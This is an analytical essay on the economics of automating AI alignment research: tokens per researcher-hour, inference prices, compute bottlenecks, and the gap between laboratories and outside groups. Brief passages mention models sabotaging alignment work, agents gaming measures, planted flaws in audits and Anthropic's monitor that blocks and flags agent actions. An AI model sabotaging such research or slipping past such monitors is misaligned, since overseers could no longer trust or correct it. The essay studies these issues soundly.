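Finnveden assumes the group has a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023, which together could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. In a year at half their full speed, these chips could train a model with about 11 trillion parameters. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the same chips, still at half speed, could then run enough copies of the model to produce roughly 23 million tokens a second, which Finnveden rounds to 20 million.

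Finnveden then assumed that 100 of these tokens would advance alignment as much as one second of a researcher's work, and that the model would generate them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens a second per stream, each simulated researcher would work five times as fast as a person. Working 24 hours a day instead of eight would triple its output, so it would do 15 months of work per month of lead. He put the number of simulated researchers at 15,000.

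That number seems too low. Ten streams of 50 tokens a second use 500 tokens a second, and 23 million divided by 500 is 46,000. Finnveden's footnote appears to include the factor of three for round-the-clock work in each researcher's speed but omit it from the total work. Including it in both makes a month of lead worth 690,000 researcher-months, compared with 225,000 in the published version.

A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in the assumption that a second of research takes 100 tokens, a number Finnveden says he "more-or-less made up". If it took 1,000 tokens, the estimate would fall from 46,000 researchers to 4,600. He also warned that a shortage of human supervisors could slow the work, and that the lead would disappear immediately if someone stole the model.

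### How tokens grow with the length of a task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how many tokens agents need for tasks of different lengths. Its paper *More compute, more capability* (2026) covers 78 of AISI's own security challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. A footnote gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

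One million tokens per hour of human work is about 280 tokens per second, and one billion per 40-hour week is about 7,000 per second. If these rates replace Finnveden's 100 tokens per second, his chips could run about 16,500 simulated researchers at the first rate and 660 at the second.

The gap between those two rates doesn't fit the rest of the footnote. AISI reports that the number of tokens follows a power law,

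tokens = a × (human time)^b

with a fitted exponent b of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A 40-hour task would then take 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, not 1,000 times as many. If the hour took one million tokens, the week would take 13 to 40 million. A week could only reach a billion if the hour took at least 25 million. AISI lists the underlying work as forthcoming, so outsiders can't yet check the fit, and "millions" and "billions" are best treated as loose descriptions.

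Two examples help to narrow the range. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens an hour, or 60 million for a 40-hour week if token use grows in proportion to time. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A billion tokens for one week is therefore probably near the high end.

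Token use could also grow somewhat faster than in proportion to task length. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the length of task that different models can handle, in both human time and reasoning tokens. Across models, a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of 1.18. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need about 77 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

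Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expects the computing an agent needs to grow roughly in proportion to task length, up to a point. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that a longer task is simply more work, for an agent as for a person, so the agent's cost stays at a constant share of the human cost. Past a certain length, which is greater for better models, each further increase in length takes much more computing. On tasks whose results are easy to check, Greenblatt suggests that an agent past this point might need eight times the computing for a task twice as long.

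That would be an exponent of 3, so a task 40 times as long would need 64,000 times as many tokens. Any conversion from tokens to researcher time therefore depends on whether the research falls within the range the agent handles efficiently. Greenblatt's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that, in METR's published curves, the length of task a model can complete seems to grow more than proportionally with compute when tasks are short. For some models, it seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute. Greenblatt objected that METR gets these curves by cutting off long attempts early, which makes agents look worse on small budgets than they would if they had planned for those budgets. Ord accepted this.

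AISI cautions that it has tested the relation only on software and security tasks, that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the tokens needed for success vary little between attempts at the same task, so it is reasonable to speak of the number of tokens a task needs. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks the next model would solve, and that number is unknown for a research question that no agent has yet answered.

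### The price of a researcher-week

The price of a researcher-week depends on which tokens are counted. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), Codex used more uncached tokens than Claude Code but cost less, because most of Claude Code's bill came from cached reads. AISI counts all tokens, whereas Finnveden's figure of 23 million tokens per second covers only those the model writes. Since cached input takes much less compute, the chips in his estimate could support more researchers than the 660 calculated above.

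The 200-call agent session priced earlier gives a rough cost for a realistic mix of tokens. Its 10.2 million tokens cost $44 without caching ($4.31 per million) and $6.24 with caching (61 cents per million). The table applies these rates to a 40-hour week.

| Assumption | Tokens per second of human work | Tokens per week | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million tokens for the first hour, exponent 0.7 | 92 | 13 million | $8 | $57 |
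| Finnveden's guess | 100 | 14 million | $9 | $62 |
| One million tokens for the first hour, exponent 1.0 | 280 | 40 million | $24 | $173 |
| One billion tokens a week | 7,000 | 1 billion | $612 | $4,314 |

A person's week costs $6,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. The agent is cheaper in every row, and in the last row caching reduces its cost from 72% of the person's to 10%. Finnveden's guess falls within the range that AISI's exponent gives for a million-token hour. If all 14.4 million of his tokens were output, however, they would cost $288.

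AISI's bills support the cached rate. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If those runs used their full budgets, they cost about 20 cents per million tokens on average and always less than $1.20, so a billion tokens would cost about $200 at the average rate and less than $1,200 at the highest. The rate would be higher if some runs ended early.

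These prices are for successful attempts. AISI's relation also uses the cheapest success on each task, so a typical success costs more. Suppose each attempt by an agent at a week-long task costs $612, an expert spends a day checking it at a cost of $1,200, and one attempt in four succeeds. Each success then costs $7,248 on average, which is more than paying a person to do the task. The agent has to succeed at least 30% of the time to be cheaper, assuming that the person always succeeds and nobody checks the person's work.

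In the experiments on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues' agents used about $130 in model calls, on average, to beat the best human idea for a failure. If that idea took its author the full eight hours allowed, the agents spent about $16 for each human hour they replaced, close to the billion-token week's cost of about $15 an hour. Counting the time spent on all the human ideas, about four per failure, would lower the agents' figure to $4. But these tasks had automatic scores, and the people could not test their ideas.

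### Estimates of how many researchers the computing could replace

Greenblatt made an earlier estimate of how much expert labour AI companies will have when AI first matches top human experts at research. He expected such AI to be expensive at first, at about ten times the cost of a person. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. With human experts at $300 an hour, and AI that works about four hours for every hour a person works, this gives

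$15 million / ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

Previous estimates, including one by Finnveden, implied tens or hundreds of millions of copies. They assumed that a company could run the copies on the computers it had used for training, and that each copy would need a modest amount of computing power. Greenblatt's figure is lower because he expected the first expert-level AI to need a lot of inference for each task. The shortage might not last. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, his figure would rise from 20,000 to a million.

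The answer depends almost entirely on the hourly cost. At $15 an hour, the rate for a billion-token week, the same $15 million would pay for about four million human equivalents. But $15 is a price for tasks that agents can already complete, while Greenblatt's $3,000 an hour is for AI that matches experts at every kind of mental work, so the lower rate doesn't imply that a company could hire four million top experts at that price.

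The exchange rate also changes with the size of the budget. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) draws separate curves showing how agents' and people's scores rise with spending. On most tasks today, agents do better than people at small equal budgets but worse at large ones. METR calls the largest equal budget at which an agent still matches a person the agent's "expenditure horizon". A team that can use both should pay for agents until the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. METR adds that spending should include all the costs of the work, such as experiments.

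*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. In this analogy, adding up the hours the robot saves would overstate how close it is to clearing the tree.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with expert contestants on programming contests, using Elo, the rating system from chess. An agent that started afresh many times and kept its best answer gained about the same number of points each time its tokens doubled. Agents that worked continuously did no better than this after the harness had summarised their history a few times. Expert contestants improved faster the longer they worked. A billion tokens may therefore equal a researcher's week on a collection of short tasks, but much less than a week on a problem where each step depends on the last.

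OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was already using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, not just safety. For comparison, eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour.

At 61 cents per million tokens, $600 buys nearly a billion. By the highest rate in the table, the median researcher would direct five researcher-weeks of agent work every week. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday across its research staff, but this measures how long agents run, not how much useful work they do.

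Spending can also change too quickly for an annual budget. A chart from the same OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, shows median spending of about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A budget based on June's spending would have covered only a quarter of late August's.

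### Whether more agents can make up for a shortage of experiments

Ten thousand simulated researchers, each using a billion tokens a week, would cost about $320 million a year in model calls. They would also need GPUs for experiments. In Chen and colleagues' searches on small models, GPU time cost up to about half as much as the agents' model calls, a ratio that would add up to around $150 million here. In their search on a 72-billion-parameter model, GPU time cost six times as much as the model calls, which would add $1.9 billion. If a laboratory can pay for the agents but can't get the GPUs, the value of extra agents depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments.

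Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far an organisation changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the organisation increases its ratio of computing to labour by about 2%. The usual formula for research effort R, with research computing C and cognitive labour L given equal weight, is

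R = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Cognitive labour here includes both people and agents. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case each is of limited use without more of the other. The table shows how much research effort grows if a laboratory adds labour but no computing for experiments.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
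|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in agents raises research effort barely more than a tenfold increase does, and no number of agents can more than double that effort.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its two versions of the estimate give opposite answers. The first uses raw computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies moved towards it so strongly that the share of their spending on wages fell, as happens when one input can replace the other.

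The second version counts how many experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. In this version σ is estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

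Sampling error can't explain the disagreement between the two versions. Even with the wider of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, which allows for doubts about their data, the 95% ranges are about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, on opposite sides of 1. The answer therefore depends on which version describes research correctly.

Whitfill and Wu lean only moderately towards the second. Their data come from four companies and include guesses about wages and computing. For example, they assume that every company divided its spending between research computing and training in the same proportion, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They also treat labour as uniform, which leaves out the possibility that faster or cleverer researchers get more from each experiment.

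Other work has often assumed a value between these extremes. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses σ = 1 and tests how much the choice matters. If scientists are harder to replace than σ = 1 implies, it may be best to invest more in them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also combines the inputs with σ = 1, but gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending in the United States. Ten times the labour then gives about five times the research effort, and a hundred times the labour gives about 25 times the effort. The 70% is an average over all research, much of which uses far less computing than AI research.

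"The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (2026), by two METR researchers and seven other economists, looks at whether shortages of data, computing or experiments would stop AI from speeding up its own development. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) reports that the authors don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and that their estimates of the quantities involved are "very loose".

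These studies are about making models more capable, and the balance may be different in safety research. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method on a small model in half an hour on one GPU, so a team could buy more experiments along with more agents. In their search on the 72-billion-parameter model, however, doubling the agents without adding GPUs would have cost another $8,000 and left the number of experiments unchanged, so it would have helped only if the extra agents chose better experiments.

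### Tasks that agents can't yet take over

Human labor can limit research, as can computing for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology can make agents cheaper to run on the tasks they already handle, or reduce the share of tasks that need a person. The distinction matters for a budget because making agents cheaper doesn't, by itself, reduce the number of tasks that need people.

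Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, tries to identify those tasks in alignment. He sorts research by how easily someone can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the work combines. This gives him four categories:

| Work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
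| Specified technical execution | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months for most alignment tasks |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Progress continues, with theory probably slower than experiments |
| Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold improvement, but no major change within 18 months |
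| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks formalisation is the main bottleneck. In three of the five research agendas he considered, researchers said they hadn't found the right precise questions. An agent can suggest 20 ways to define a problem, but he doubts it can tell which one captures the original concern. He therefore recommends funding senior researchers with good judgement, and tools that let them direct many agents, rather than people to carry out experiments. He admits there is little quantitative evidence on formalisation and has low confidence in some of his advice.

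Suppose half the time on a project goes to execution and half to formalisation and judgement. If agents made execution instant, the project would take half as long, and spending more on inference for execution couldn't shorten it further. If agents also doubled the speed of formalisation and judgement, the project would take a quarter of the original time.

The trial with unpublished conference papers fits Africa's division fairly well, since the agents handled the engineering but made poor early decisions about data and method.

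Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck will be designing measures that agents can't game. This overlaps with Africa's view, because one of his main examples of formalisation is turning a vague worry about deception into a test that really detects it. They differ more on how the problem might ease. Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong methods will help. Africa thinks that better ways to check claims about alignment could make some formalisation automatable, and that general reasoning could improve suddenly, but he doesn't expect either to make much difference within 18 months.

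The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that automating alignment research could fail. Developers might never get AI that safely does this research at least as well as top human experts, because their models sabotage the work, nobody can evaluate the results well enough, there are too few good examples to train on, or nobody puts in the practical effort. Or they might get such AI but lack the time, computing power, money, staff or attention from leaders to use it enough.

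Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental alignment research than about conceptual work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He suggests using automated experiments to improve methods for evaluating everything else. Heavy spending on inference for execution then makes sense even if Africa is right about the bottleneck, as long as the experiments are aimed at making fuzzy work easier to check.

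He considers the shortage of resources extremely serious and has no clever answer to it. Developers would have to commit computing power and staff, and slow the development of stronger models to make time for the work. The amount of work in Finnveden's calculation also depends on the time available. A group with 46,000 simulated researchers would get 1.38 million researcher-months of work from a two-month lead, and none without a lead.

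## Price and access data on laboratories and outside groups

Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also do alignment research, but most of them pay list prices for inference and can use only the models that companies have released. Falling prices let these groups do more research for the same money. The laboratories benefit too, and they have larger budgets and better models, so cheaper inference could narrow or widen the gap between them and outside groups.

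### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model able to reach a given score on five benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that they found the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics problems and by 39% to 43% for game-based puzzles.

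Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also compared prices at a fixed benchmark score in *The Price of Progress* and found that they fell five- to tenfold each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%.

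| Study | What the price buys | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | A fixed score, from the cheapest model | Down 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score | Down 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run on a frontier model | Up 3- to 18-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability | Down 40% (1.7-fold) |
| Zhu | A token from the same model | Down 7% |
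| Zhu | A completed task at constant capability | No clear change |

### Why the estimates differ

The 7% and 40% figures differ because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so an index that tracks each model's price separately misses most of the improvement.

The difference between 40% and 13-fold is harder to explain. Emberson and Roodman track only the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's main index covers the whole market. But when Zhu looked only at the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level.

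Zhu's index also gives an obscure model as much weight as a popular one. He was able to check the effect of this for 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025. Their price fell about sevenfold in a year with equal weights, and about 22-fold when weighted by tokens bought. Those rates are close to the ones in the other studies, but they cover only one marketplace in one year.

The rate of decline also varies over time. Half the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new capability falls by about 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter after two years (about fivefold a year), so an average depends heavily on how many of the capabilities are new. The choice of score can affect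 the rate even more. In a 2025 Epoch AI study that Zhu cites, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score required.

A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a task takes. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but has withdrawn the result he gave in an earlier version of his paper. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. The data can't show whether the price per task rose or fell, and they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

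All of these studies depend on benchmarks, which can make cheap models look better than they are. A model's score is inflated if its training data included the questions. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall slowed to between 29% and 32% a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that distilled models, small ones trained to imitate larger ones, tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. That brittleness could matter in a long audit.

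Zhu's prices also poorly reflect what agents cost to run. He assumes three input tokens for every output token and no discounts, whereas the agent in the 200-call session priced earlier reads 50 tokens for each one it writes, nearly all at the cached rate. If providers have made caching cheaper, the cost of running agents has fallen faster than his index shows.

For a safety project, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. By the earlier estimate, a search on one alignment failure costs up to $2,660, including $960 for the agents' model calls. The same search would cost $1,774 after a year of 13-fold price decline, or $2,276 after a year at Zhu's rate. Despite the much slower decline, the second total is only 28% higher, because most of the money goes on people and GPUs. The total could rise instead if a team insisted on the newest model. If the model calls became three times as expensive,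 the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the search would cost $4,580.

### What outside groups can already do

The argument that the gap is narrowing relies largely on work that is already cheap. Outside groups can run Petri and Anthropic's released research code themselves, and the weak-to-strong experiment cost $18,000, or three months' pay for a researcher earning $72,000 a year.

Cheap commercial models make more work affordable. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #189*. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much. Without caching, the 200-call session would cost $1.10 on Haiku and $44 on Opus. A weaker model will fail more often, so its work needs more checking, but AuditBench's investigator found a useful share of the planted flaws using an earlier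 Haiku model.

Open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With an open-weight model, an outside group can train a flaw into the model, read its internal activity, or use the importance-sampling method for rare harmful replies, none of which it can do through a provider's interface. No company can withdraw a copy the group has already downloaded.

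The weights are free, but running the model requires chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Renting eight of them for a month at the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier would cost about $17,500, nearly as much as the whole weak-to-strong experiment. A group with only occasional work would usually spend less by paying a provider by the token.

Groups can also save money by waiting. If the cost of a new capability falls by 66% every three months, a group that waits four months pays about a quarter of the launch price. The delay may not matter for research on how to measure sycophancy, but it does matter for an audit of a model that millions of people started using this week.

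The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, four months brings as much progress as seven or eight months used to. The estimate covers only one company.

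### What the laboratories use

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

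About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at only about 50 of the most serious.

Chen and colleagues' agents cost $4 an hour in model calls. At that rate, 30,000 agents running all year would cost about $1 billion. This estimate combines an agent count from Anthropic's internal platform with a price from a separate experiment, so it isn't Anthropic's bill. As a rough check, agents on the platform made just over a billion decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour. If each decision took one call at three cents, the price with caching in the session discussed earlier, the annual cost would be about $370 million. However,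 a decision may involve more than one call, and both estimates use list prices.

Anthropic also measured how much of its computing went to safety work, which Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes as including alignment, interpretability and evaluation. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of all the computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Safety work may therefore rely more on agents, and less on large training runs, than the rest of the company's research.

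These shares are a weak measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers them conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on expertise than on computing. A single week may also not be typical.

If only 12% of the 30,000 agents worked on safety, that would still be 3,600 agents, which would cost about $126 million a year at list price. An outside group with $1 million a year for model calls could keep 28 agents running.

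OpenAI's figures show how fast such use can grow. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reads one of the company's charts as showing that its median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that by October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, more than the total cost of Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

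The amounts are again at list prices, and a laboratory's own cost is lower because it doesn't pay itself a profit. But Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. When computing is scarce, a laboratory can't sell customers the tokens its researchers use, so the list price may be a fair measure of what it gives up.

Not all of this spending produces useful research. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI suggests that early access to models gives laboratories time to develop ways of using them, and that large budgets then let laboratories apply those methods at scale.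 He thinks the size of this advantage is hard to measure.

The UK institute's budget experiments support part of his argument, since newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues note that high-budget results show what a well-resourced user could achieve, while low-budget results show what everyone else could. If each new model widens that gap, a group limited to small budgets falls further behind the laboratories even when it uses the same model.

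### Models that outsiders can't buy

Outside groups can't buy some of the laboratories' advantage. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models stronger than any the public can use, and that they apply something like 10,000 times more computing to them. The 10,000 figure is rough, but it would be about right for 30,000 agents compared with a person who runs three.

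An unreleased model may be the one safety researchers most want to study. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. OpenAI's staff can investigate those failures, but outsiders can only read what the company publishes about them.

Released models can also become unavailable. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for a few weeks, and GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval when Fable 5 returned. Mowshowitz, in *AI #175*, complains that the episode set a precedent for ordering a model's removal at 90 minutes' notice. Such a gap would make it hard to complete a study that compares a model's behaviour over several months. Answers from OpenAI's researchers give some idea of how much they value reliable access. The company asked what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer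 was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

Rate limits matter most to groups that depend on subscriptions. The mathematicians who paid $1,200 for subscriptions got work that would have cost $13,681 at list prices, a discount of more than 90%. If tighter limits forced them to pay by the token, their costs would rise 11-fold, which would cancel nearly a year of the fastest price decline in the table. In autumn 2026 OpenAI changed its subscription tiers and cut some of their limits.

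A provider's safeguards may also block outside researchers who test jailbreaks or simulate cyberattacks, because their requests look like misuse. Anthropic has a verification programme for users who do security work, which it expanded in October 2026. Such a programme helps those who qualify, but they must spend time applying, which a laboratory's own staff don't have to do. It also lets the company decide who may test its products.

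### Grants and embedded evaluators

Grants and free credits from providers can make up for a small budget, at least on small experiments. A $10,000 credit would pay for the model calls in ten searches like Chen and colleagues'. The median OpenAI researcher would use it up in just over four days. In a search with a 72-billion-parameter model, it would cover the agents for a week but not the $48,000 of GPU time, so a grant that includes GPU time would be more useful than API credits alone.

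Larger sums are available for particular purposes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping laboratories inspect one another. That money could run between about 140 and 570 agents for a year at $4 an hour each if all of it went to inference. However, most of the inspection work will be negotiating access and reviewing evidence.

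Government institutes have sometimes had access that isn't for sale. For example, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview to test. Such arrangements depend on politics, and by the start of October 2026 Mowshowitz was reporting that the White House was "actively cutting off" the institute.

Anthropic has also promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving people from several independent organisations access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as its compute use. In late September, leaders of the major technology companies signed a White House accord that calls on laboratories to embed evaluators. Mowshowitz describes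 the accord as "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally enforceable.

METR had deep access to Anthropic when it investigated how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It saw internal test scores, training data on computing and efficiency, and the company's spending on agents over time, and it interviewed about 15 staff. Its full report ran to about 100 pages. In return for access, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on them.

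The public knows METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR reports that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outside group that had seen only the first batch of data might have reached a different conclusion with equal confidence.

Embedded evaluators would reduce the gap in information more than the gap in research capacity. A handful of people inside a laboratory can learn things that outside groups couldn't learn on any budget. But they can't replace many independent groups that are free to choose their own questions and publish the answers.

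### When an outsider gains and still falls behind

A simple model shows how prices and budgets interact. Suppose the price of inference falls by a factor f each year for everyone. An outside group's budget grows by a factor a each year, and a laboratory's by a factor b. After t years,

outsider's inference = starting amount × (a × f)^t

laboratory's inference ÷ outsider's inference = starting ratio × (b / a)^t

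The outsider can do more each year if a × f is greater than 1. It falls behind relative to the laboratory if b is greater than a. Both happen when the laboratory's budget grows faster than the outsider's and the price falls quickly enough to outweigh any cut in the outsider's budget.

In the example below, an outsider has $100,000 to spend each year. A laboratory starts with $10 million and triples its budget every year, the rate Greenblatt assumed for computing. One search by a team of agents costs $1,000 at first, and the price falls to a fifth of its previous level each year.

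| Year | Price of a search | Outsider's searches | Laboratory's searches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | $200 | 500 | 150,000 | 300 |
| 2 | $40 | 2,500 | 2,250,000 | 900 |

After two years, the outsider does 25 times as much work, while the laboratory's lead grows from 100-fold to 900-fold. That lead does not depend on how fast prices fall. If they fell by Zhu's 40% a year, the outsider could run 278 searches in year 2, and the laboratory would still run 900 times as many. If both sides always used the newest model and its price tripled each year, the outsider could run only 11 searches, while the laboratory would stay at 10,000.

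The cost of checking limits how many extra searches an outsider gains from cheaper inference. If each search also takes a day of a specialist's time, at $1,200, the outsider can afford 45 searches in year 0 and 81 in year 2. Free inference would raise this only to 83. The laboratory must pay for checking too, so its lead still grows with its budget, as long as it can find enough qualified people. According to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, laboratories' headcount has grown by about 140% a year since the launch of ChatGPT.

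Prices needn't fall equally for laboratories and outside groups. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute about threefold of that to better algorithms, which also cut a laboratory's own costs. The remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3 comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. Competition helps only the customers, because it lowers providers' profit margins but not the laboratory's costs. If the laboratory's budget tripled every year, competition alone would have to cut prices threefold a year to offset it. That is nearly all of the 3.3-fold fall at the top of the range, and profit margins can't shrink that fast for long.

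The effect of a growing ratio depends on the task. On some tasks, more inference stops helping beyond a certain point. Suppose both sides are looking for a hidden flaw that a single investigation finds 13% of the time, as Anthropic's investigator agent did. Suppose also that investigations are independent and reviewers recognise a correct answer. An outsider who can afford ten investigations has a 75% chance of finding the flaw, while a laboratory that runs 1,000 is almost certain to find it. After a fivefold fall in price, the outsider can run 50 and has a 99.9% chance. The laboratory now runs 300 times as many investigations as the outsider, but its chance of finding the flaw is barely higher.

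That result assumes that flaws stay equally easy to find. If a flaw in next year's model were five times harder to detect, with a 2.6% chance per investigation, the outsider's 50 investigations would have only a 73% chance of finding it. The lower price would not have improved the outsider's chances, and the laboratory would still be almost certain to find the flaw.
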